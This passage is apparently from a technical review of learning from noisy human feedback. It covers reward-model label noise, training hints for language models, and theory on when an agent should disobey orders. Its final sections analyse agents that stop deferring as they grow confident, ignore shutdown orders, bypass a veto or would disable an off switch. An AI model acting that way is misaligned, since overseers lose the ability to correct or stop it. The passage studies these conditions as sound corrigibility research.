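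Pan and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that varied from answer to answer. They compared CleanRM on three data sets with 20 other methods for handling noisy labels. Their main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Data set | Ordinary training | TrainRef, the best rival | CleanRM |
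|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error. When the researchers replaced the separate noise ratios with one ratio for the whole data set, R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. The test favoured separate ratios because its flips varied by design, but real labels are also likely to be less reliable on hard cases than on easy ones.

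The gains carried over to other models. With a reward model based on Qwen3-8B, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.611 to 0.764, and with one based on Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 0.635 to 0.776. TrainRef scored slightly lower, at 0.749 and 0.759. Pan and colleagues then used reward models to train both language models with GRPO and tested them on HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For Qwen3-8B, an automatic judge rated 67 per cent of answers safe with ordinary reward training and 79 per cent with CleanRM. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 52 to 70 per cent. The judge counts a refusal as safe, and the tests didn't measure whether the models still answered harmless requests.

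### Dropping labels and weighting words

Several of the same researchers had earlier built SelectiveRM, which needs no clean labels, and described it in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It matches the data set's labels to the reward model's predictions, again keeping the total difference between matched items as small as possible, but leaves a fixed fraction of the data unmatched. The reward model doesn't train on the unmatched labels, which are the ones that contradict its predictions for similar answers. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.087 with ordinary training, 0.275 with the best of the other methods tested and 0.308 with SelectiveRM. In the CleanRM tests, which used different label flips, SelectiveRM did worse than CleanRM on all three data sets, so a few clean labels do seem to help.

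*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights each *token*, a word or part of a word, separately, because a rejected answer may contain many good sentences and a preferred one may contain a mistake. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the language model gives them, then compares the ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two answers. If the rejected answer's token ranks much higher than the preferred answer's, that position gets less weight. With the settings Zhu and colleagues chose, all weights lie between about 1.1 and 2.0, so PORT never removes a token completely.

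On HH with 20 per cent of the labels randomly flipped, an automatic evaluator rated 56 per cent of answers safe after PORT and 45 per cent after plain DPO. With 40 per cent flipped, the figures were 53 per cent for PORT, 48 per cent for Dr.DPO, the next best method, and 38 per cent for plain DPO. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, PORT had the highest win rate with Llama-2-7B, but a method called SamS was slightly ahead with Qwen3-4B.

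Zhu and colleagues also show that the timing of downweighting matters. They derive a condition under which downweighting brings the training updates closer to those from clean labels. When fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the condition fails at the start of training. The model's rankings don't yet separate correct labels from flipped ones, so downweighting a pair removes more correct information than error. The condition holds later, when the model ranks most clean pairs correctly. PACMR-DPO partly allows for this because u is zero for every pair at the start, so all its weights begin at 0.5.

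### When disagreement looks like error

The researchers tested all four methods by treating an existing set of labels as correct and flipping some of them, so they knew the flipped labels were wrong. In ordinary data, nobody knows which labels are errors, and a label that disagrees with the majority may accurately record what a person wanted.

Suppose nobody flipped any labels in the batch of 100 pairs, and the 20 unusual labels came from people who really prefer answer B. Plain DPO would learn the true split of 80 to 20. PACMR-DPO calculates its weights only from the two answers' scores, so it can't distinguish these 20 labels from flipped ones with the same scores. If it gave them the same weights as before, the model would learn a split of 90 to 10, halving the minority's influence because they disagreed with the majority.

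The theory behind PACMR-DPO allows for real disagreement. If no labels are flipped, the ideal ratio of the two weights is 1, whatever the split in preferences. But it is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether any were flipped. A 74 per cent share for A could come from a 90 to 10 split with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, or from a real 74 to 26 split with none flipped. The temporary labels make this worse, because once the model is 60 per cent sure of an answer, the upper level treats that answer as correct, and the upper-level loss is lowest when the model is certain.

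Clean labels can help distinguish errors from minority preferences only if they include the minority's views. The CleanRM paper suggests getting a clean set through expert audits or repeated labelling. Qu and colleagues made theirs by reversing any label that three language models all judged wrong. Either procedure could remove a minority preference before training begins. The CleanRM paper illustrates noise with a choice between two appropriate replies, one offering practical help and the other emphasising empathy. It supposes that the true preference is for practical help, so people who prefer empathy count as a source of noise.

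The same doubt affects estimates of how noisy public data sets are. For the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels that are probably wrong. It flagged 3.6 per cent of HelpSteer, 39 per cent of HH and 48 per cent of SHP, another set of human preferences. The SHP figure is at least as likely to reflect many pairs with no answer that everyone prefers as actual errors, because labels that were wrong 48 per cent of the time would be little better than coin tosses. SelectiveRM leaves out a share of the data equal to Cleanlab's estimate, so it would discard about 125,000 judgements from HH. Pan and colleagues tested the method only on the three data sets with the lowest estimates, and they acknowledge that it may fail when errors follow a systematic pattern.

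PORT, too, gives ambiguous cases less influence. In a small test with 128 pairs, Zhu and colleagues found that it learned faster from pairs that the starting model already ranked clearly than from the rest. A separate reward model agreed with the data set's labels on 83 per cent of the clear pairs but only 59 per cent of the others. Zhu and colleagues present the slower learning as protection against noise, but people also have the most reason to disagree about ambiguous pairs.

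One response is to take account of who gave each label, which none of these four methods does. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses information about each person, such as age or gender, to estimate how closely that person's choices follow a single reward shared by everyone. The method multiplies the difference in reward between two answers by a scale s, which depends on the person's characteristics and is learned together with the reward. The scale works like λ in the noisily rational model but can be negative. If A's reward is 2 points higher than B's, a person with s = 1 chooses A 88 per cent of the time and a person with s = −1 chooses it 12 per cent of the time. The paper describes people with a scale of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial.

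This helps when people share a goal but differ in how careful or knowledgeable they are. It doesn't help people who want something else, and can make their position worse. If a group consistently prefers B, the method can fit its labels with a negative s. Every further vote the group casts for B then raises the estimated reward of A, whereas PACMR-DPO would at most ignore the group.

Liu and colleagues also calculate confidence intervals for the rewards, so developers can check whether two answers' rewards differ by more than the uncertainty in the estimate. But the intervals describe uncertainty about the one shared reward, so with enough data they would become narrow even if people were deeply divided.

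Liu and colleagues cite other researchers who learn a separate reward model for each person. A consistent minority preference then isn't treated as a labeling error, but each model has much less data to learn from. Separate models suit an assistant that can give different people different answers. When one answer has to serve everyone, as with a rule about which requests to refuse, someone still has to decide how much each group's preference counts.

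A cheaper check would be to show the same person the same pair again later. If the first label was a careless slip, the person would usually choose differently the second time. They would usually repeat a choice that came from a real preference or from misunderstanding the question, so developers would also have to ask people for their reasons to detect misunderstandings.

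## Using hints and prior beliefs early, then relying on them less

An agent may need to rely less on guidance because the guidance is wrong, or because it is right but won't be available later, as with hints given only during training. Many methods reduce the influence of all guidance as training goes on. This can help in both cases, but it doesn't reveal which one applies.

### Planning with a guess about each state

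A prior can take the form of a guess h(s) at the best return obtainable from each state s. Potential-based shaping can use such a guess as its potential, but the agent still has to plan over the whole task. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the guess to shorten the planning as well. Their method, HuRL, changes both the reward and the discount factor:

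new reward = r + (1 − λ)γ · h(next state)

new discount factor = λγ

Here λ is a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1. With both changes in place, the agent values an action at

r + γ · [(1 − λ) · h(next state) + λ · V(next state)]

where V is the value that the agent estimates from its own experience. At λ = 0, the agent looks one move ahead and takes the person's guess for everything after that. At λ = 1, the guess disappears and the original task returns. HuRL starts with a lower λ and raises it on a schedule, which moves control from the guess to experience.

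A common measure of how far ahead an agent plans is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.999 this is 1,000 steps, and a λ of 0.95 cuts it to about 20. The agent needs much less experience to plan over 20 steps, but it then learns about a distant goal mainly through the guess.

### What a bad guess costs

Suppose an agent can end an attempt at once for a reward of 10, or enter a room where its next move earns 20 and ends the attempt. At γ = 0.9, entering the room is worth 18, so entering is better. But if the person guessed that the room was worth 0, the agent values entering it at only 18λ, and takes the 10 whenever λ is below about 0.56. More experience doesn't help while λ stays that low, because the wrong guess is still part of the agent's estimate, even if the agent has learned exactly what the room is worth.

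Cheng and colleagues show the same effect on a chain of ten states. The agent can collect a small reward on the left, but the best policy is to go right, past a penalty. When given a bad guess, the values that a short-sighted policy would earn, HuRL failed to find the best policy at λ = 0.5, but it is certain to find it as λ approaches 1. The values earned by moving at random were a good guess, although random movement earned even less from the starting state, because they rose and fell along the chain like the true values. Only the differences between states matter, so adding 50 to every guess would change nothing.

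If the guess is never off by more than ε, apart from such a constant shift, the loss in return that it causes is at most

ε · (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.9, this limit is about 30ε for λ = 0.5 and about 2ε for λ = 0.95. Whether the guess is too high or too low also matters. An overestimate can attract the agent to a bad state, but if the guess is suitably pessimistic, only its errors along the best policy's path affect the result. Optimism was safer for Q-learning's starting values because experience overwrites them, whereas HuRL keeps adding its guess until λ reaches 1.

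In the experiments, the guesses were mostly good. One task was to move a simulated robot arm to a target. The reward was −1 for every step until the arm got there, and the guess was based on the remaining distance. HuRL learned the task much faster than ordinary training or potential-based shaping, both of which did poorly. For four other simulated robots, the researchers derived the guess from recorded runs of 50 partly trained policies. HuRL usually learned faster on these robots too, but the gain was small on one, and HuRL may have settled on a worse policy on another.

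The researchers tuned the schedule for each task, and in three of the five the best setting kept λ practically constant, so the guidance hardly faded. For the arm, λ stayed at 0.5, so the designer's guess supplied half of each estimate of the future throughout training. These results show the benefit of a good guess, but not how well an agent recovers from a bad one. The schedule also doesn't depend on the quality of the guess, unlike a learned weight on a shaping reward. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a bad guess can slow learning, and suggest adjusting λ to the quality of the guess as future work.

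### Storing advice and reusing it less often

Advice about actions can fade in a similar way. In *persistent advising*, which Bignold and colleagues described in 2023, the agent stores each piece of advice with the state in which it received it. When the agent returns to that state without new advice, it repeats the advised action with a certain probability and otherwise chooses for itself. Under this rule, called *probabilistic policy reuse*, the probability starts at 80 per cent and falls over time. If it fell by a twentieth of its current value after every episode, it would be 48 per cent after ten episodes and 6 per cent after fifty.

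Because this advice only steers exploration, an agent that follows wrong advice sees the true result and can learn that the action was poor.

In tasks with continuous measurements, the same state almost never comes up twice. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) found that an agent that could reuse advice only in exactly the same state did so 18 times on average while learning cart-pole, and never while learning to control a four-legged robot. An earlier remedy sorts states into clusters and shares advice within each cluster. But the usual method for choosing the number of clusters gave only two for the robot, so the agent could apply advice about one posture to a very different one.

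Liang and Cruz instead store advice in a *latent space*. A neural network turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers. They train the network to predict a teacher's actions, so situations that call for similar actions get similar numbers. The agent looks up the five most similar stored situations and combines their advice if it is consistent enough.

This sped up early learning on all four tasks tested, but the advice sometimes did harm later. On a pole-balancing task with continuous forces, rewards suffered in later episodes, probably because the agent was averaging unsuitable advice. On the four-legged robot, a looser standard of similarity sped up early learning but kept the agent from converging. The simulated adviser in these tests was always right, so the errors came from reusing good advice where it didn't apply.

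Another test used an adviser that was right only 90 per cent of the time. The method was still sensitive to the errors, as other advising methods are. Liang and Cruz explain that the network finds similar situations but doesn't evaluate the advice.

A falling reuse probability can also make an agent stop following a valid request. If a person asks the agent to read the gauge every time, the agent follows the stored advice 80 per cent of the time at first and hardly ever by the end, although nobody has withdrawn the request.

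### Why an unsolved problem teaches nothing

For language models, a hint is usually text added to a question during training. Its main use is with questions that the model never gets right. GRPO often compares answers in groups of eight, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training signal for each answer is

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

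in practice with a tiny number added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all eight are right.

If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight independent attempts is 8 per cent at p = 0.01 and 83 per cent at p = 0.2. Hard questions can make up much of a training set. The small model that Yu, Yang and colleagues trained in *KnowRL* (2026) gave no correct answer in eight attempts on 41 per cent of the training questions.

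A hint that raises p restores the signal, but the model then learns to answer with the hint, which it won't have when it is deployed.

### Measuring reliance on a hint

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents HiLL, a method that trains a second language model to write hints whose benefit should last after the hints are removed. When the first model fails all eight attempts at a question, the hint writer receives the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The first model then attempts the question eight times with each hint.

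The *hint reliance* of a solution measures how much likelier the model is to write it with the hint than without it:

reliance = log P(solution | question and hint) − log P(solution | question)

HiLL averages this quantity, which uses natural logarithms, over the correct solutions the model produced with the hint. An average near zero means the model was about as likely to write those solutions without the hint.

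Xia and colleagues prove that the average has two parts:

average reliance = log(p_h / p) + D

where p_h is the success rate with the hint and p the rate without it. D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it measures how far the hint changes the mix of correct solutions, and it can't be negative.

If a hint raises the success rate from 5 to 50 per cent, log(p_h / p) is ln 10, or about 2.3. When the hint makes every correct solution ten times as likely, D is zero and the total is 2.3. But if the question has just two correct solutions, A and B, and the hint raises A's share of correct answers from 10 to 90 per cent, D is about 1.76 and the total is about 4.06.

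Since D is never negative, rearranging the formula gives a *transfer bound*:

p ≥ p_h · e^(−average reliance)

The bound gives 5 per cent at a reliance of 2.3, which is exactly the true rate without the hint. At a reliance of 4.06, it guarantees only 0.9 per cent, although the true rate is still 5 per cent.

The bound describes a model at one point in training, so only an experiment can show whether training on the hinted answers will raise p. The bound also implies that a hint can't make a very hard question much easier for the model while keeping reliance low. If the model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, any hint that raises this to 50 per cent has a reliance of at least ln 500, or about 6.2.

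### How HiLL rewards the hint writer

HiLL gives the hint writer a high reward for hints that produce a mixture of right and wrong answers without much reliance:

hint reward = chance of a mixed group × e^(−reliance per token / 0.3)

HiLL counts negative reliance as zero and gives a reward of −0.2 to any hint that breaks the format or reveals the answer. If one hint leads to four correct answers out of eight with a reliance of 0.3 per token, and another leads to one correct answer with a reliance of 0.05, their rewards are 0.37 and 0.56. The second hint gets the higher reward even though it helps less. HiLL then trains the first model on the eight answers that followed the hint with the highest reward.

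The reward uses reliance per token, whereas the bound uses the total for the whole solution. A reliance of 0.1 per token reduces the reward by only 28 per cent, but over a 500-token solution it adds up to 50, where the bound guarantees practically nothing. The formula can still rank hints usefully, but the theorem doesn't justify the ranking.

The experiments support this. Tested without hints on six sets of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 21.9 per cent after plain GRPO, 23.7 after HiLL without the reliance term and 24.6 after full HiLL. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.1, 42.7 and 44.2. Penalising reliance accounted for between a third and a half of the gain over GRPO. It also led to shorter hints that suggested a strategy instead of setting up the algebra. However, each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model.

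### Other ways to limit hints

*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces NuRL, a method that prepares hints in advance. The model receives each question with its answer, explains why the answer is correct, and then reduces the explanation to a general clue. They found that hints helped less the more they revealed. Giving the model the correct answer hurt training most, because the model learned to copy it. The hints were correct, but the model could use them to succeed without learning to solve the problem.

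NuRL adds hints late in training, once ordinary GRPO has stopped improving, and only to questions where every attempt failed. On MATH 500, a standard set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 58.0 per cent with NuRL and 56.9 with GRPO alone. Unnecessary hints lowered the score below GRPO's. Using hints from the start gave 56.1, and adding them to every question gave about 53, whether early or late.

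Some evidence also suggests that hints teach the model to solve new problems. Before training, the model solved 67 per cent of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least once in 1,024 attempts. Training with GRPO lowered this to about 64 per cent, while training with NuRL instead raised it to 70 per cent.

*ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the model being trained the opening of a stronger model's solution as a hint. The hint is longer when the model fails more often without help, so the guidance fades as the model improves instead of following a fixed schedule. In most of the tests, the maximum hint was 20 per cent of the solution, so a model that fails six attempts out of eight gets about 15 per cent, and one that never fails gets almost nothing.

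Zhang and colleagues also found that comparing hinted and unhinted answers within one group can be harmful. If four hinted answers are right and four unhinted ones are wrong, the hinted answers get an advantage of +1 and the unhinted ones get −1. Training then reinforces continuing someone else's solution and discourages everything the model tried alone. In their experiment, the success rate of hinted answers kept rising while that of unhinted answers collapsed. ADHint corrects for this by giving more credit to unhinted successes. If the success rates are 25 per cent without hints and 75 per cent with them, it doubles the advantage of a correct unhinted answer and cuts that of a correct hinted one by a third.

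KnowRL reduces the number of hints. It divides the knowledge needed for a problem into points, such as a theorem or a general principle, and tests which combination helps the starting model most. Before training, that model averaged 60.5 per cent without hints, 61.0 with all the points and 63.9 with a selection of fewer than half of them. The points also interact. Even when any one of several points could be removed without harm, removing them together often gave worse results than removing just one.

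The table compares average scores after training, with no hints at test time. Each row uses its own set of tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

| Method and model | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|
| HiLL, Llama-3.2-3B | 21.9 | 24.6 |
| HiLL, Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| NuRL, Llama-3.2-3B | 35.9 | 37.5 |
| NuRL, OctoThinker-3B | 42.6 | 44.4 |
| NuRL, Qwen3-4B | 79.3 | 80.1 |
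| ADHint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| KnowRL, Nemotron-1.5B | 68.6 | 70.1 |

The gains range from 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. KnowRL compares its results with those of JustRL, a simple training recipe for a model of the same size. Yu and colleagues also report a gain of 9.6 points over the untrained model, but most of that could come from reinforcement learning itself.

### When the hint is wrong

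Testing the same model with and without a hint helps to separate the two reasons for relying on it less. The hint is doing harm if the model does better without it, but if the model does worse, the hint is useful and the model still depends on it. After training, KnowRL's model averaged 70.1 per cent without hints and 74.2 with them, which shows that it hadn't absorbed everything the hints could offer. The higher score doesn't measure unaided ability, because the researchers derived the hints from correct solutions to the test problems and chose the most helpful ones.

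Hint reliance can't be used to make this distinction. Reliance is high when a correct hint contains the hardest step of the solution. A wrong hint that the model ignores has a reliance near zero, because the correct solutions are just as likely without it.

The results in the table provide little evidence about wrong hints, because HiLL, NuRL and KnowRL base their hints on known answers or correct solutions, and ADHint assumes that its hints are correct. Hints can still contain errors. Xia and colleagues reproduce a HiLL hint that puts the answer to a geometry problem at "just above 25", when it is exactly 25. They present the hint as an example of conceptual guidance, although it is slightly wrong and almost gives the answer away. With it, the model solved the problem in about one in eight attempts.

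A badly wrong hint may do little direct harm as long as a program checks the final answers. If every hinted attempt fails, the advantages are all zero, and HiLL goes back to the original question. A hint that leads to the right answer through faulty reasoning is more dangerous, because the program checks only the answer and training reinforces the whole solution. ADHint trains the model on the words of the hint when an attempt succeeds, but blocks any correction to those words when an attempt fails. If the hint opens the solution wrongly but the model recovers and gets the right answer, training can make that wrong opening more likely.

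A model may also ignore a correct hint. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) insert hints into a model's reasoning as it works, making them more explicit when the model stalls and less explicit when it makes progress. The model often dropped the hint and returned to its own approach, so the researchers blocked words such as "Wait" and "But" for the first 200 tokens after each hint. Their hints should usually be right because the hint writer works from a reference solution. With a less reliable source, the same block would make it harder for the model to reject a wrong hint.

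## When an agent that learns from orders should disobey them

People who give an agent an order, rather than a hint, expect the agent to carry it out. But people sometimes order the wrong thing, and an agent that has seen many orders may know more about what a person wants than the latest order reveals. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote two papers on when such an agent should obey, one about orders in general and one about the order to switch off. They found good reasons for an agent to defer to people, but those reasons weaken as the agent becomes surer of its own judgement.

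### Orders as evidence

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts with two cases involving a self-driving car. The car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In their model, a person orders an action at each step, and the agent then chooses an action, which may be a different one. The true reward depends on the person's own preferences, so both of them want the same outcome. Only the person knows those preferences. The agent has to infer them from the orders, an approach known as *inverse reinforcement learning*. The model gives each action a reward of

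θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a *feature*, a measurable property of the action, such as how fast or how comfortable a route is. Each θ is how much the person cares about the corresponding feature. The agent can see the features but has to estimate the θs. In most of the analysis, actions have no effect on later steps, so the agent never has a reason to experiment.

Milli and colleagues define two quantities:

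obedience = probability that the agent does what the person ordered

autonomy advantage = average reward of the agent's action − average reward of the ordered action

A blindly obedient agent has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of zero. An agent can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying, because the two rewards are equal whenever it obeys.

The best possible agent weights each preference that could lie behind the orders by how likely it is, then picks the action with the highest average reward. Milli and colleagues prove that its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it can expect compared with always obeying, is at least zero at every step. The agent can always take the ordered action, so it disobeys only when it expects a higher reward from another.

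They also prove that this agent is blindly obedient only if the person is rational, meaning that the person always orders the best action. In that case, any preferences that fit all the orders so far also make the latest order the best choice, so the agent has no reason to disobey. Always obeying a person who sometimes orders a worse action gives up some reward.

### Why obedience falls as the agent learns

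For example, a robot might make its owner either coffee or tea every morning. The owner always prefers the same drink, which is worth 1 to them, while the other is worth −1. They are half asleep when they order, so they ask for the right drink only 80 per cent of the time. The robot knows this error rate but not which drink they prefer. It obeys the first order because it has no other evidence. After two orders for coffee and then one for tea, there is an 80 per cent chance that the owner prefers coffee, so the robot makes coffee despite the latest order.

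| Order | Robot obeys | Robot makes the preferred drink |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 80% |
| Third | 84% | 90% |
| Fifth | 81% | 94% |
| In the long run | 80% | 100% |

Obedience falls towards 80 per cent, the share of orders that are right. Milli and colleagues prove in general that if the agent's estimate of the preferences converges on the truth, its obedience converges on the probability that an order is the best one, and its autonomy advantage converges on the highest possible value.

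On the third morning the robot disobeys 16 per cent of the time, and one in five of those refusals is wrong because the first two orders were both slips.

If the owner orders the right drink only 60 per cent of the time, the robot's long-run advantage is 0.8 a day, compared with 0.4 with the more careful owner. But the robot learns more slowly from such orders, so on the third morning its advantage is only 0.10, compared with 0.19 with the more careful owner. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations.

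These results hold only if preferences never change. If the owner orders coffee ten times and then stops liking it, the robot will treat the next nine orders for tea as mistakes.

### When the agent's model lacks a feature

The theorems also assume that the agent's list of features includes everything the person cares about. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when that list is incomplete. They simulated a noisily rational person and used 10 actions and 10 features, with random values for the features and for the person's preferences. With the right features, the agent earned more than a blindly obedient one, and its obedience fell over time, as the theorems predict.

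Removing some features from the agent's model made the agent disobey more than it should have. Its autonomy advantage could then become negative, meaning that it would have done better to obey every order. Adding irrelevant features made the agent more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, but it still reached the highest possible advantage in the end.

The gauge from the grid example shows how a missing feature causes this. Suppose the direct route to the goal takes eight moves and the route past the gauge takes ten. A reading is due one day in five, and taking it is worth as much to the person as saving ten moves. The person never makes a mistake, so they order the detour on days when a reading is due and the direct route on the others. But the agent's model has only one feature, the number of moves. The agent concludes from the orders that the person prefers short routes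 and makes a mistake about one time in five, so it takes the direct route every day.

According to the agent's model, each refusal saves two moves, for an average gain of 0.4 moves a day. In fact, each refusal also loses a reading worth ten moves, so the agent loses an average of 1.6 moves a day. It can't learn this from further orders, because it interprets every order to take the detour as another slip.

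If the agent had a feature for reading the gauge when it is due, it could explain every order and would learn to obey them all. An irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the floor, would do little harm. The agent would need more orders to learn that the person does not care about the floor, and until then it would have more possible reasons to obey. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving an agent too many features rather than too few.

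An agent that can modify itself might create this problem on its own, according to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026). To improve its score on a narrow task, it could drop concepts that seem redundant, such as consent or harm. Later corrections involving those concepts would then look to the agent like noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

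### Testing the model on the first ten orders

Milli and colleagues also looked for a way to detect missing features. Their test uses an agent that acts on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. They prove that this agent obeys its first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. No other agent that acts on an estimate of the preferences is more likely to obey a first order. An agent that starts with a strong prior may refuse even a sensible one.

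Another advantage of the maximum likelihood estimate is that the agent doesn't need to know how error-prone the person is. If the person is noisily rational, a wrong guess about their error rate multiplies all the estimated θs by the same number, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. The best possible agent does need the right error rate, because it has to balance the orders against its prior.

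In the test, the agent obeys all of the first ten orders. For each one, it computes the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone and checks whether the estimate would have led it to the same action. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of the orders, its model probably lacks a feature, and it obeys every order from then on. Otherwise, it acts on its own estimate from then on. In the simulation, this agent earned more than an agent without the test when features were missing, and as much when none were.

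The test works only when the agent has enough options to compare. In the gauge example with two routes, it would detect no problem, because someone who liked long routes would also order the detour. With a third route of fourteen moves, the test would detect the problem. Someone who liked short routes would order eight moves and someone who liked long ones would order fourteen, so no preference about length could explain an order for ten.

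*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an agent that passes the test with a seriously faulty model. The person always orders the better of two actions. The agent can't tell the two apart, and it always performs the worse one when it acts on its own. It appears to predict every order perfectly, so after the trial period it starts acting on its own estimate and performs the worse action indefinitely. If the better action were shutting down, the agent would ignore every order to do so.

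### The off-switch game

Shutdown is a special case because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what would make an agent leave its off switch enabled.

In their game, an agent is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent can act at once and bypass the person, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0. The agent's incentive to defer is

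average value of deferring − average value of the better alternative

Suppose the agent believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. A rational person would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The incentive to defer is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, the expected loss that the person prevents.

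Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent's incentive to let a rational person stop its action is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. A rational person would stop the action only if it were bad, so the agent loses nothing by letting them decide.

The agent defers because the person's decision carries information about U. If the switch operated at random, deferring would yield either U or nothing by chance, and the agent could always do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

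### How certainty and distrust weaken deference

People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to a person who makes the wrong choice with some probability e. In the example, the person then allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.8 − 1.2e

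This is more than the 0.4 for acting at once as long as e is below one third. The table repeats the calculation for agents that are more confident the action is good.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
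| 98% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.2% |

An agent that is 90 per cent sure will defer to a person who errs one time in ten, but it will stop deferring if it becomes 98 per cent sure, even though the person is no less reliable. An agent can also stop deferring because it trusts the person less. If it is 80 per cent sure, it will stop when its estimate of the person's error rate rises from 30 to 40 per cent.

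An agent that learns from people updates both of these estimates, and the updates can reinforce each other. A confident agent takes disagreement as a sign that its adviser is unreliable, so each attempt to correct it can make it less willing to accept the next one.

Wängberg and colleagues also allow different error rates for good and bad actions. This matters because a confident agent expects most vetoes to be mistakes. Suppose an inspector stops every bad action but also one good action in twenty. If the agent is 98 per cent sure that its action is good, deferring is worth 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 and acting at once is worth 0.94, so the agent would bypass even an inspector who never misses a bad action.

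Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a noisily rational person instead. At a typical noise level (β = 1), this person allows the action worth +1 about 73 per cent of the time and the one worth −2 about 12 per cent of the time. An agent that is 80 per cent sure its action is worth +1 should still defer, because deferring is worth 0.54 and acting is worth 0.40. At 98 per cent, it should act, because deferring is worth 0.71 and acting is worth 0.94.

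For an agent whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that

incentive to defer = σ² × S − |μ| × P

Here S measures how strongly the person's approval depends on the action's value, and P is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge, which shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. The second term is what the agent would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random.

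Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The car already has the right goal, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. But the car relies on its own estimate of the person's reliability, so it would also disobey an adult whom it wrongly judged to be as unreliable as a toddler.

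In simulations, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible.

### Costs, later rounds and other sources of information

The agent's willingness to defer also depends on the assumption that asking has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) lists this as one of three fragile assumptions, along with a rational person and a single-round game. In the example, asking a perfect person is worth 0.4 to an agent that is 80 per cent sure, but only 0.04 to one that is 98 per cent sure. A small delay, or a small charge for the person's time, could make the second agent act without asking.

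In a longer game, shutdown also ends the agent's chances to act and learn later. An agent that expects to do a lot of good in later rounds would count losing those chances as a loss each time a person shut it down by mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the person at the switch is the agent's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the agent might prefer to disable the switch, learn about U from them and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats having no other source as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

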